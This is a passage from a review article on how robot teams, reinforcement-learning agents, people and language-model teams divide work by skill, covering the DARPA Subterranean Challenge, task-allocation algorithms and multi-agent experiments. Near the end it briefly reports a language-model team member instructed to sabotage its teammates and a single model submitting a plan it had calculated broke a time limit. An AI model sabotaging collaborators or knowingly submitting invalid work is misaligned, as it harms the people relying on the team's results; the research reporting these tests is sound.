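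The researchers compared this with the second of CoSTAR's two practice runs, in which the team explored 60% of the course and found 11 of 20 objects. The human team sent three legged robots in first and kept the wheeled ones as backups. *An Addendum to NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2025) describes a moment in that run when two legged robots were in the caves, one was in the urban section and a wheeled robot was in the tunnels. The program had matched robots to terrain in the same way.

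The scores are harder to compare. The course that Ginting and colleagues describe held 40 objects, so finding 14 would be 35%, compared with 55% in the practice run. The practice run lasted 30 minutes, half as long as the final prize run, and Agha and colleagues list only five robots in it. The three legged robots covered about 85% of the total distance of 1.63 km. The wheeled robot got stuck after 180 metres and the drone after 60.

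It was also the only one of CoSTAR's three runs at the event that went to plan. The team scored one point in the first practice run, when a camera failure disabled its scoring system. In the prize run it found 13 of 40 objects with seven robots, after faults in the robots' locomotion systems disrupted the deployment. That total is close to the simulated 14, but the team regards the run as a failure.

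The same team, CoSTAR, designed the robots, directed them and built the model. Agreement between the program and the supervisor therefore suggests that the model captures how the team thought about its robots, but the model could also repeat the team's mistakes. The simulation can show which roles follow from a given set of crossing probabilities and how the roles would change with them. Testing whether the probabilities are right would require counts of real robots succeeding and failing at each hazard. We also don't know whether the computed plan would have found more than the supervisor did, because the program never directed the real robots.

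The model also simplifies breakdowns. In the second practice run, a legged robot fell with 22 messages about possible objects still unsent. Another legged robot later came close enough to collect some of the data and relayed 10 of the messages to the base.

### Other teams' choices

The Australian team CSIRO Data61 used robots with different bodies but gave them all similar sensors, based on a spinning laser scanner and cameras. Hudson and colleagues explain that this let each robot use the others' maps and let the ground robots run the same software with little adjustment.

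The team's measurements show a trade-off between climbing ability and fitting through narrow passages. A large tracked robot could climb 43-degree slopes and 25 cm steps but needed a passage one metre wide. A small tracked robot could fit through a 75 cm passage but managed only 30-degree slopes and 12 cm steps. Neither could replace the other everywhere, whereas the legged robot could replace the wheeled one throughout the simulated building.

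*Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes CSIRO's prize run. The team had two large tracked robots, a pair of legged robots, and two drones that rode on the tracked robots' backs. The legged robots went in first because they were more agile and could climb stairs. The tracked robots followed and dropped radio relays, which the legged robots were not equipped to carry.

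The robots bid for tasks in a kind of auction. If a corridor was too narrow for one robot, a smaller walking robot could take it over, according to Discover. But the supervisor also had a large part in assigning the work, so the robots' bodies affected their roles partly through what people believed those bodies could do. One legged robot spent 73% of the run on tasks in areas the supervisor had marked as priorities, and one tracked robot spent 54% of it following the supervisor's waypoints.

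The legged robots made 55% of the correct detections and covered 51% of the ground, so the two body types contributed almost equally. Three of the four ground robots were out of action before the end. The last tracked robot could not fit through a low cave with a drone on its back, so the supervisor had the drone take off. The tracked robot then got near a fallen legged robot, and the team scored its final point with 25 seconds left. CSIRO had left a smaller tracked robot at home because its small travelling crew could not have supported a fourth type of robot.

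CSIRO finished with 23 points, tied with CERBERUS, which won because it had reported its last point earlier. Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022), in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, describe a team that relied on four robots of the same legged model. Two "Explorers" had better terrain sensors and a zoom camera for going deep into the course, and two "Carriers" each held four radio relays. A wheeled robot parked near the entrance to extend the network. The Explorers scored 16 points and the Carriers 7. One Carrier scored 6 of those 7 while exploring the urban section, so the two roles overlapped.

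The table gives the kinds of robot each finalist had and its score in the prize run.

| Team | Kinds of robot | Points (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| CERBERUS | Legged, one wheeled relay, drones | 23 |
| CSIRO Data61 | Tracked, legged, drones | 23 |
| MARBLE | Legged, wheeled | 18 |
| Explorer | Wheeled, one legged, drones | 17 |
| CoSTAR | Legged, wheeled, drones | 13 |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | Wheeled, tracked, legged, drones | 7 |
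| Coordinated Robotics | Wheeled, tracked, drones | 2 |
| Robotika | Wheeled | 2 |

A review by the competition's organisers, summarised by Kottege and colleagues, found that the most successful teams mixed robots with different bodies and functions. The scores are weak evidence that mixing was the reason for their success, because seven of the eight teams used mixed robots. The two lowest-scoring teams had no legged robots, but they were also self-funded, while every DARPA-funded team brought at least one, according to *ArtPlanner* (2023), a paper on CERBERUS's navigation software.

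The two teams that tied for first are a closer comparison, since CERBERUS scored all its points with one type of robot and CSIRO used two. But each team had only one prize run, and after an hour most teams had only one or two working robots left, so one more fall could have changed the ranking.

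## Learning who can do what

The planners described earlier need a figure for how well each robot does each task, and often nobody has one. A specification sheet may give a robot's speed on a hard floor but not on mud, and its figures become outdated as motors wear. The team has to learn its members' skills from how the work goes. Some engineers keep the planner and correct the figures it uses. Others train neural networks to control the robots directly, so that the division of labour results from training.

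### Correcting a robot's suitability as it works

Emam, Mayya and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Teams*, build on the method of Notomista and colleagues, in which a specialisation matrix lists how well each robot suits each task. They describe every task by a cost function whose value falls as the robot gets closer to finishing. For a robot driving to a goal, this could be the square of its distance from the goal. Their program repeats four steps.

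1. It takes the robot's last position and the command it received, and calculates where the robot should be now.
2. It compares the task's cost at that expected position with the cost at the robot's actual position.
3. It raises the robot's suitability if the robot has done better than expected, and lowers it if the robot has done worse.
4. It solves the allocation problem again with the new figures.

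For robot $i$ and task $m$, the update is

$$s_{im}[k+1]=s_{im}[k]+\beta_1\,\alpha_{im}[k]\left(V_{im}^{\text{expected}}[k]-V_{im}^{\text{actual}}[k]\right),$$

where $V$ is the cost, $\beta_1$ sets how fast the figures change, and $\alpha_{im}$ is 1 if the robot currently has the task and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a robot is 2 metres from its goal and should have moved 10 centimetres closer, but it is stuck in mud. The expected cost is $1.9^2=3.61$ and the actual cost is 4. With $\beta_1=0.1$, the robot's suitability drops from 1 to 0.961. It drops by the same amount at every step until the program switches to another robot, which it can do without a map of the mud.

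Emam and colleagues tested this in the Robotarium with three ground robots, three simulated quadcopters and six goals. The quadcopters could not enter a no-fly zone and the ground robots could not cross a river, but the program had no information about either obstacle and initially gave every robot a suitability of 1 for every goal. The team reached all six goals in about a minute, after several reassignments. The quadcopter that first headed for the goal in the no-fly zone ended with a suitability of 0.82 for it. That was still high for a robot that could not reach the goal, but low enough for the program to assign the goal to another robot.

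Because of the factor $\alpha_{im}$, the program updates a robot's suitability only for tasks the robot is doing. A robot that is never assigned a task therefore keeps its initial suitability for it, however well it would perform. The problem is worst for a robot that starts with a suitability of zero. Assigning it to the task does nothing to meet the team's target, so the program is not driven to assign it, and without an assignment its suitability stays at zero.

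A team can discover overlooked skills by trying members on tasks they don't seem suited to, though this lowers output during the trials. Setting every robot's estimated ability to 1 at the start is an easy way to prompt these trials, because every robot then looks able until it fails. But the trials stop once all the tasks are going as expected, so the program can still miss a robot that would have done one of them better.

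A suitability figure that has fallen also stays low after the robot moves to another task, even if the mud dries. For obstacles that may be temporary, Emam and colleagues add a recovery term, which pulls each suitability back towards its usual value, more strongly the longer it has been too low. They tested it with four robots and four goals, and changed which goals were off limits to which kind of robot halfway through. All four robots succeeded before the change and three did afterwards. The recovery term had restored the fourth robot's suitability for a goal it could not reach, so the program sent it back there. The right rate of recovery depends on how often conditions change, which the program cannot predict.

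### Learning from what teams achieve

The update works when each robot's own progress can be measured. If three robots lift a crate together, the result does not show what each robot contributed. In *Learning Task Requirements and Agent Capabilities for Multi-agent Task Allocation*, Fu, Smith and colleagues (2022) use the same kind of trait matrices as the planners, but infer the numbers from many such results. Someone first has to state which robots have each capability and which tasks need it. A linear program, a standard method for finding the best values within a set of limits, then calculates the amounts from the teams that succeeded.

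For each capability, the program sets the tasks' requirements as high as it can while every successful team still meets them. Doubling all the capabilities and requirements would not change which teams meet them, so the program also makes the robots' capabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the smallest teams that have lifted a crate are two large robots, one large robot with two small ones, and four small robots. The program gives a large robot a capability of ⅔, a small one ⅓ and the crate a requirement of 4/3, which all three teams meet exactly. It predicts that one large and one small robot will fail, because their combined capability is only 1. If it had rated both kinds at ½, the requirement could be no higher than 1, and the program would predict that any two robots could lift the crate.

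In artificial problems with up to 40 tasks, the program saw at most 200 randomly chosen teams per task, out of as many as 46,656. Its predictions about the rest were wrong in around 0.5% to 2% of cases. The error rate rose to between 2% and 6% when a tenth of the starting information about who had which capability was wrong. The problems came from the same additive model that the program assumes, so the tests show only that it finds the right figures when that assumption holds.

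A more demanding simulation used five kinds of robot that explored an area and picked up blocks. The researchers ran 73 combinations of team and task, and counted a team as successful if it beat a time limit in at least four of five runs. The program rated robots with a sensing range of 1.5 metres at twice the perception of those with a range of 1 metre. It misjudged only one of the 73 combinations, but it seems to have learned from those same combinations. For a task that combined finding a block with picking it up, the researchers also had to enter perception and lifting a second time, as separate capabilities.

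This method can also underrate robot types that have never been tried. If a type appears in no successful team, crediting it with capability does not help the program raise any requirement, so the type tends to get a low capability estimate.

The methods so far count every trait that a task requires as equally important. Mallampati and Ravichandar (2023), in *Inferring Implicit Trait Preferences for Task Allocation in Heterogeneous Teams*, estimate each trait's importance from an expert's past allocations. If a coach's goalkeepers all have about the same reach but very different sprint speeds, the coach probably cares about reach. That inference fails if every available player has the same reach, because the coach then had no choice. Their formula therefore uses two measures of variation:

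$$w=\frac{D}{2}\cos(2V+0.5)+0.5.$$

Here $V$ is how much the amount of the trait varies from one of the expert's allocations to the next, and $D$ is how much it varies among all the available agents. Both are standard deviations divided by averages. A weight $w$ near 1 means the trait matters, near 0 means it doesn't, and 0.5 means the allocations give no evidence. With $D=0.8$, a trait that the expert keeps steady at $V=0.1$ gets a weight of 0.81, and one with $V=0.9$ gets 0.23. If $D=0$, the weight is 0.5 whatever the expert did.

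Mallampati and Ravichandar tested the formula on simulated experts whose preferences they had set. It put the traits in the right order of importance every time with 1,000 allocations to learn from, and 81% of the time with 100. Plans that used the weights met the important requirements better than plans that treated all traits alike. The correction for $D$ helped less, and its effect was statistically significant in only one of three tasks.

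They also used the program to sort teams of eleven into goalkeeper, defenders, midfielders and forwards, based on ratings of about 3,600 footballers from the video game *FIFA 20*. With the 12 most important of the 37 traits, it matched players to their recorded positions as accurately as an unweighted method that used all 37, and took about half the time.

The formula is misleading when experts have more than one good strategy. In Srikanthan and Ravichandar's example, coalitions search either slowly with long-range sensors or quickly with short-range ones. If an expert uses both strategies equally often, $V$ is 0.6 for both speed and range. With $D=0.8$, each trait gets a weight of only about 0.45, although both strategies depend on these traits.

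### One network or several

Engineers who train a team by multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) must decide whether its agents will share a network. With one shared network, every agent's experience trains the same weights, so the team usually needs less practice. But agents with the same network and the same observations act alike. With separate networks, agents can settle into different roles, but each learns only from its own experience, and an agent that joins later has no network to run.

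In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) found that sharing network parameters among all agents helped or hurt depending on the environment. They proposed automatically grouping agents by their abilities and goals, and sharing a network only within each group.

In 2023, Bettini and colleagues compared robot teams in which every robot has a copy of the same network (GPPO) with teams in which each robot has its own network (HetGPPO). In both versions, a robot's network encodes what the robot observes, sends the result to neighbours within radio range, adds up the messages that arrive and chooses an action. Training adjusts both the messages and the actions.

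In one task, two robots of different sizes, joined by a rigid bar, had to get through a wall with a large gap and a small gap. HetGPPO learned to send each robot through the gap that fitted it. GPPO never got the pair through. The robots' observations did not include their sizes, so GPPO's shared network could not tell them apart.

In another task, two identical robots in a narrow corridor could swap ends only if one waited in a recess while the other passed. HetGPPO learned this in about 20 rounds of training and GPPO in about 300, so a shared network does not always learn faster. GPPO's shared network had to use the robots' positions and speeds to determine which one should wait.

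Noisy readings disrupt that kind of decision. On two real robots, errors in the measured speeds made GPPO switch the roles back and forth, and it finished only 5 of 10 runs within a minute. HetGPPO did as well as it had in simulation, because the choice of network does not depend on a sensor. When Bettini and colleagues added noise to the readings of the heavy and light robots described earlier, the shared policy sometimes made the heavy one move. In a third task, with noise of 0.2 during training, HetGPPO succeeded more than 80% of the time and GPPO less than 40%.

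### Why a number is not enough

A common way to let agents with a shared network act differently is to add each agent's number to its observations. HetGPPO's noise tests used shared networks without these numbers, which had to infer the roles from sensor readings. The tests therefore do not show that numbering is brittle under noise, although later papers cite HetGPPO as evidence that it is. An agent's number is constant, so a faulty speed reading does not change it. Bettini and colleagues object to numbering because Christianos and colleagues found that it works less well as the agents have to learn more roles, even when the network is large enough to store them all.

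Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, used two simple games to look for the cause. One rewards agents for choosing different actions and the other for choosing the same action. The table gives the average reward.

| Game | Agents | Separate networks | One shared network | Shared network with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose different actions | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Choose different actions | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
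| Choose the same action | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Choose the same action | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Neither extreme suits both games, and numbering is a weak compromise that gets worse as the team grows. The researchers traced this to conflicting updates. Suppose two cooks share a network and both see an empty pot. Training should teach cook 1 to fetch onions and cook 2 to fetch a bowl, but these lessons push the same weights in opposite directions. In the game that rewards different actions, a network that received only the number did better than one that also received the observations, and its updates hardly conflicted.

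HyperMARL uses a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. The hypernetwork turns an agent's number into a policy, and only that policy receives the observations. In a task where four agents had to spread out, HyperMARL did as well as a separate network for each agent, while a shared network that received the agents' numbers did poorly. HyperMARL also did well in tasks that call for identical behaviour. Performance fell when the hypernetwork received the observations too.

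The agents in these games have the same abilities, so their roles can depend only on their numbers. In a team with unequal skills, a policy can use a robot's number in place of its skill. If robot 3 is always the strongest, a policy that has learned "robot 3 carries the concrete" scores the same as one that has learned "the strongest robot carries the concrete". HetGPPO learns the first kind of rule in the wall task, since nothing would direct the large robot to the large gap if the two networks were swapped. Testing which rule a policy has learned requires changing the team.

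### Capabilities in place of numbers

In *Generalization of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Policies via Awareness and Communication of Capabilities*, Howell, Rudolph and colleagues (2024) trained shared neural networks on five teams of four robots. Some networks received each robot's identifying number, and others received its capabilities. In one task, the robots differed in how much timber and concrete they could carry to a building site. In the other, they differed in sensing radius and had to form a connected sensor network that covered as much ground as possible.

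On the training teams, networks given the robots' ID numbers earned about as much reward as networks given their capabilities. The researchers then mixed the same robots into 100 new teams of three, four or five. Each robot kept its number, so the networks with numbers could still identify it, but the networks with capabilities did better in both tasks. The researchers could not test the networks with numbers on robots with new capabilities, because there was no sensible number to give a new robot.

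The sensor task showed that robots may also need to know what their teammates can do. The best networks in that task passed information about capabilities between robots, while in the transport task each robot did well knowing only its own. A transport robot can see how much timber the site still needs, but how far a sensor robot should stand from a neighbour depends on the neighbour's range.

### CASH

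In *CASH* (Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks), by Fu, Jain and colleagues (2025), a shared network encodes what each robot has observed so far. At every step, a hypernetwork takes the robot's capabilities, its teammates' capabilities and its current observation, and generates the weights of the final layers, which choose the action. All robots share the same trained parameters, but each gets its own final layers.

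The researchers compared CASH with two shared networks, one that received the robots' capabilities as extra inputs and one that did not. In the firefighting task, three robots with different speeds and water capacities put out two fires. In the mining task, four robots with different capacities for two materials filled a quota of each. The researchers trained the networks with QMIX and MAPPO, which are forms of MARL, and with DAgger, which imitates an expert.

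The test teams included robots with abilities outside the range seen in training. Some firefighters were faster or slower than any in the training teams, and most of the miners could carry twice the usual total. The table shows how often each network succeeded with these teams.

| Task and training method | No capabilities | Capabilities as inputs | CASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting, QMIX | 49% | 56% | 67% |
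| Firefighting, MAPPO | 15% | 43% | 68% |
| Firefighting, DAgger | 0% | 8% | 92% |
| Mining, QMIX | 63% | 83% | 88% |
| Mining, MAPPO | 43% | 74% | 83% |
| Mining, DAgger | 7% | 30% | 83% |

CASH had the highest success rate in every row, with 60% to 80% fewer adjustable parameters. With imitation learning, where the networks had far less data, it led the network with capabilities as inputs by 84 percentage points in firefighting and 53 in mining. With the two MARL methods, the lead ranged from 5 to 25 points, and the 5-point lead, in mining with QMIX, is well within the spread between training runs. In three of the four MARL cases, adding capabilities to the inputs raised the success rate more than adding the hypernetwork afterwards. In mining with MAPPO, for example, the inputs added 31 points and the hypernetwork another 9. The exception was firefighting with QMIX, where the inputs added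 7 points and the hypernetwork 11.

On fixed teams, CASH also needed less training than separate networks and performed slightly better. Robots with separate networks behaved more differently from one another than CASH's robots did, but this did not improve their performance.

To test whether capabilities affect what a robot does, the researchers gave a network the same observations several times, each time with a different team member's capabilities. They measured how far its choice of action shifted, where 0 means no change. In firefighting with QMIX, the shift was 0.28 for CASH and 0.15 for the network with capabilities as inputs. In mining with QMIX, the shifts were 0.16 and 0.07, respectively. Because only the capabilities changed and the networks received no identifying numbers, the shifts reflect capability, not identity.

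A shift in behaviour is not always useful. In firefighting with MAPPO, the network that took capabilities as inputs shifted its behaviour more than CASH did (0.64 against 0.58) but succeeded much less often with unfamiliar robots.

Fu and colleagues also cut one robot's capability by 75% halfway through a run, which is close to swapping skills in a working team. In a transport task, CASH's average reward was 11.7 with the failure and 14.8 without it, while the network with capabilities as inputs earned 9.8 and 12.9. In a hunting task, where some robots find prey and others catch it, CASH earned 70 with the failure and 89 without it, while the other network earned 51 and 61. CASH stayed ahead, but the failure reduced its reward by as much as the other network's in transport and by more in hunting. Its lead therefore seems to come from better teamwork in general rather than better adjustment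 to the failure. The rewards also don't show which robot took over which job.

CASH did worse in one test with larger teams. After training in mining with MAPPO in teams of 12, it succeeded with unfamiliar robots 71% of the time, compared with 88% for the network with capabilities as inputs and 90% for the one without them. CASH also can't use a kind of capability that was absent from its training, and it needs up-to-date figures for the kinds it can use. An estimate like Emam and colleagues' could supply those figures, but then the problem of the untried robot would apply to CASH too.

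### Roles that follow events

Skill cannot determine every role, because some roles have to change while the robots' abilities stay the same. In *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026) built a task in which one agent must hold a door open by standing on a pressure plate while its teammates pass. The agent left behind can follow once a teammate stands on another plate beyond the door. Their system uses one shared network, and a hypernetwork generates a small adjustment to it for each agent only when an event occurs, such as a door opening or an agent dropping out. It was the only one of the five systems they tested that solved the task.

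CASH, one of the other four, succeeded about half the time in a task where agents spread out to reach separate targets, while the event-based system almost always succeeded. This result is weak evidence about capabilities, since the agents were identical by default and CASH presumably had to generate its weights from their ID numbers. HyperMARL also failed in this task, although Tessera and colleagues had found that it matched separate networks in a task of the same name. The results therefore seem to depend heavily on the set-up.

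Büchi and colleagues also varied the agents' speed, pushing force or sensor range beyond the values used in training. Their system's success rate hardly changed and stayed higher than CASH's. This shows that the team can cope with different abilities, but not that its members trade jobs when their abilities change. The system also needs people to define the events in advance and a central computer that receives every agent's observations.

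Other work still focuses on the robots' abilities. *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination* (2026) extends HetNet to larger teams and noisy radio links. In HetNet, robots learn to cooperate with their own class and with other classes. Howell and colleagues had criticised the original HetNet for being limited to a fixed set of robot types.

*Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (2026) trains a navigation policy on three kinds of robot and tests it on a fourth, whose ability to turn depends strongly on its speed. It also tests the policy on robots that can only drive forwards, which stayed safe although the policy had never controlled one. This is evidence that a policy can use capabilities it wasn't trained on, but not that it can assign jobs by them, because avoiding collisions doesn't require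 a division of labour.

In *Coordination of Heterogeneous Teams with Uncertain Task Requirements* (2026), the uncertainty is about the tasks. Each simulated robot has a 50% chance of each ordinary capability and a 25% chance of being a scout. If no robot has a given capability, one picked at random receives it. Because the capabilities are drawn afresh for each robot, a policy trained this way cannot use a robot's number to infer that robot's capabilities. The researchers tested their policy on 180 scenarios with three to six robots and five to nine tasks.

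## Whether people and language models divide work by skill

A planning program assigns work by skill because a programmer wrote a rule for it, but people and language models usually work without such a rule. The experiments with human and AI pairs found that pairs of people adapt well to bottlenecks, but a teammate's ability is harder to see than a crowded chopping board. If a team does not notice that one member is better at something, or knows it but does not use it, the difference in skill has no effect on who does what.

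### Managing teammates of unknown ability

In *Task Allocation in Teams as a Multi-Armed Bandit*, Marjieh, Gokhale and colleagues (2024) recruited 300 people online and put each in charge of a team of three, with two bots as the other members. The three kinds of task were recognising the object in a blurry picture, recognising a spoken command through noise, and unscrambling a five-letter word. In each of 20 rounds, the participant took one kind of task and gave each bot one of the other two, so there were six possible allocations.

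Each bot had a 70% chance of solving one kind of task and a 15% chance of solving either of the others, and the two bots were good at different kinds. Participants had to learn this by trial and error. A status board showed how often each member had succeeded, so nobody had to remember the results. The participant's bonus grew with the team's score.

The participants themselves solved about 70% of the word puzzles, 65% of the spoken commands and 57% of the pictures. Suppose the bots are good at words and commands. If a participant takes the word puzzles, the pictures go to a bot that will probably fail, and the team solves an average of $0.70+0.15+0.70=1.55$ tasks a round. If the participant takes the pictures, the average is $0.57+0.70+0.70=1.97$, so the participant's comparative advantage is in pictures, the job they are worst at.

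To find the best allocation, a team has to try members at tasks they may be bad at, which loses points. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Here each pairing of a member with a kind of task is one machine. Three rounds of rotation cover all nine pairings, but a single try is weak evidence. If a strong bot and a weak one each attempt the same kind of task once, the strong one does better 60% of the time, they tie 36% of the time, and the weak one does better 4.5% of the time.

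Marjieh and colleagues compared the participants with two standard strategies for such problems. The Upper Confidence Bound method rates each pairing by its success so far plus a bonus that is larger for pairings with few tries. Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible success rate for each pairing, given the results so far, and picks the allocation that would do best at those rates.

The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of participants who chose the best allocation. Someone choosing at random would pick it 17% of the time.

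| Participant's best job | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 19–36% | 35–54% |
| Words | 16–32% | 41–61% |
| Spoken commands | 0–5% | 27–46% |

People disliked the spoken commands and at first almost always gave them away, but many later took them on. Scores began at the level of random allocation and were well above it by the end. When the participant's best job was the word puzzles, the team's scores came close to those of the two standard strategies.

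Even so, roughly half or more of the participants had not settled on the best allocation after 20 rounds. Of the four people whose choices Marjieh and colleagues show, two rotated the tasks for about ten rounds and then settled on the best allocation. A third kept rotating and never settled, and a fourth kept to one poor allocation from the start. Emam and colleagues' program can make the fourth person's mistake with a robot it has never tried.

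This experiment comes close to the test of swapping skills. The bots' strengths differed between the three versions, and participants' choices moved towards a different allocation in each, so skill influenced who got which job. But the rules required members to have different jobs in every round, so skill was not the reason that they did. The bots also couldn't describe their strengths, whereas some students in Crockett and colleagues' virtual village found theirs by asking each other.

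When people can talk, they seem to use what they know about each other. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) summarise decades of organisational psychology studies in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. Human teams that know who their expert is reliably do as well as that expert, and teams that don't know usually beat only the average of their members.

### Different models, different information and different titles

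In a team of GPT-5 and Claude Haiku, the members have different skills because they were trained differently. Copies of one model have the same training, but one copy can know more than the others if its prompt contains facts that theirs lack. A role description such as "you are the reviewer" adds no knowledge, and Yang and colleagues found that assigning the roles of Planner, Executor and Reviewer didn't guarantee a real division of labour.

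Pappu and colleagues studied teams with the first two kinds of difference and assigned no roles. Four models each stated an opinion, discussed the problem for four rounds in random speaking order, and then gave final answers. The team's answer was the majority vote.

In one set of experiments, the teams mixed models of different strength, such as GPT-5, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.5, and answered 100 problems from each of five benchmarks. The benchmarks cover academic subjects (MMLU Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), short factual questions (SimpleQA), very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and mathematics (MATH-500). The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if any member's own answer was right.

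| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short of their experts by 6.3% to 41.1%. Those figures compare the team that didn't know its expert with the last column. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the shortfall is $(47.5-28)/47.5$, or 41.1%. This is a strict standard, because to meet it a team would have to recognise the right answer every time any member had it. Against the best single model, the same teams were 0.5 to 2 points behind on four benchmarks and 10.5 points behind on MATH-500.

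The paper's abstract reports a loss of up to 41.1% for teams that knew who their expert was, but the table shows a shortfall of 3.7% to 24.2% for those teams. They also beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. This comparison favours the teams, because the researchers chose the expert separately for each problem by checking which model had done best on it. Naming the expert therefore gave the team information from the answer key, which a real team would not have.

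Discussion did help, as teams that talked without a named expert scored between 2 and 14 points higher than the same kinds of team that voted without talking.

### An expert in a team of non-experts

The other experiments used three exercises from the study of human teams. In two, the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness, after a crash on the Moon in one and a fire at sea in the other. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president. A team's error is the sum of the distances between each item's position and its correct one, so an item ranked first instead of third adds two. Each team consisted of copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, copies of GPT-4o-mini, or a mixture of these two small models. The researchers made one member an expert by putting the relevant facts in its prompt.

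| Average error (lower is better) | Expert alone | One expert, not named | One expert, named | Four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

A group of four experts did about as well as one expert, so group discussion does no harm by itself. The error grew when three of the four members lacked the facts. Naming the expert hardly changed the result in the survival exercises but helped somewhat in the election.

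In another version, the researchers split the facts so that each member knew about different items or candidates. Of these experiments, this comes closest to dividing labour by skill, because each member could have decided the positions of the items it knew about. In the Moon exercise, the team's error was 110% higher than that of one agent with all the facts, and in the sea exercise it was 42% higher, even though everyone knew who had which facts. Knowing who had which facts made a large difference only in the election, where it cut the excess error from 66% to 17%, but the size of that improvement is uncertain because the standard errors were about 17 points.

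Pappu and colleagues looked for the cause in the transcripts. They used another language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, to label each turn of the conversations in which the expert was named, and two people who checked 50 conversations agreed with 94% of its labels. In the Moon exercise and the election, teams did better when the non-experts deferred to the expert, and worse when the non-experts proposed a middle position or the expert gave way. The pattern in the sea exercise was similar but not statistically significant. These are correlations, so bad discussions could also have led to more compromise.

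Compromise would hurt a larger team more. Suppose an item belongs in 13th place, and the expert puts it there but everyone else puts it 5th. If the team takes the average, a pair puts it 9th, a team of four 7th and a team of eight 6th, so the error rises from 4 to 6 to 7. In the real teams of two, four and eight, the gap between team and expert also grew with team size in all three exercises, whether or not the members knew who the expert was, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.59.

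Averaging also protects a team from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the others, the team's results were hardly worse. The researchers suspect that models compromise because their developers train them to be agreeable, but they did not test this by comparing the models with versions that lack such training.

They tested several remedies. One was a firmer instruction to adopt the expert's ranking, change it only for a clear reason and avoid averaging. The teams with a named expert in the table already had this instruction. They also tried letting members abstain, and a debate in which members see each other's answers and revise their own. With the expert named, abstaining was better than ordinary discussion on one benchmark and worse on the other four, and debate was not better than ordinary discussion on any of them.

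Finally, they used a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that work. In the Moon exercise, this cut the error from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. The selected prompt told members that the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly. This reduces the error by removing the discussion, and it works only if someone outside the team already knows who the expert is.

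Unequal knowledge did not produce roles in these experiments, but it had little chance to, because every member worked on the whole problem and had one vote. The models often failed to use a teammate's knowledge in conversation, which suggests that a team left to divide its own work might also fail to use it.

### Allocating tasks from stated efficiencies

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, had language models allocate tasks within a team. In each of 60 cases, three copies of one model divide up ten tasks in a research project, a cafeteria or a camping trip. Each copy is told its own efficiency at every task, its own supply of resources such as time, and some of the team's shared resources, such as the budget. The copies talk for up to six rounds, and one of them, the leader, makes the final decision. The reward for a task is the efficiency of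 whichever copy does it. A plan that uses more of any resource than is available earns no reward.

An example from the paper shows the kind of figures involved.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Leader | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If resources allow, the leader should do the first task, agent 1 the second and agent 0 the third, for a total of 2.6. If agent 0 lacks the time for the third task, the leader, who is next best at it, could do it but might then have no time for the first. With ten tasks and several resources, the best plan is hard to find by hand, but a standard solver can calculate it.

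The researchers compared the three agents with a single agent that had all the information, and with three agents that each had all of it. The table gives the average reward, as a percentage of the best possible, for models working without a solver.

| Model | Three agents, each with part of the information | One agent with all of it | Three agents, each with all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
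| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

With full information, three agents did better than one in all four cases. In one example, the single agent calculated that a plan needed seven hours from an agent that had only six, and submitted it anyway. In a team, an agent can object to a plan that breaks its limits. Scattered information was the bigger obstacle for the two strongest models, and it hurt them in different ways. GPT-5.1's plans were valid 98% of the time, but the valid ones earned only about 82% of the maximum. DeepSeek's valid plans earned about 87%, but more than a third of its plans broke a limit.

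Some models also ignored good advice from a tool, much as Pappu and colleagues' teams had ignored their experts. When GPT-5.1 agents could consult a solver, the solver's last plans would have earned 96.7% of the maximum, but the agents never adopted one exactly and earned 76.1%.

The efficiencies in this study exist only in the scoring rule. The copies of the model are identical and nobody carries out the tasks, so an agent with an efficiency of 0.9 is better only because the rule credits it with more. CAREB-MAS, the simulated village, also assigned skills as numbers. Wang and colleagues therefore show how well models can exchange and use skill figures, but don't test whether they would notice a difference in real ability. A high score requires assignments that largely follow the efficiencies, but resource limits also shape the assignments, and the study did not include a comparison with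 equally efficient agents.

### When one strong model does better alone

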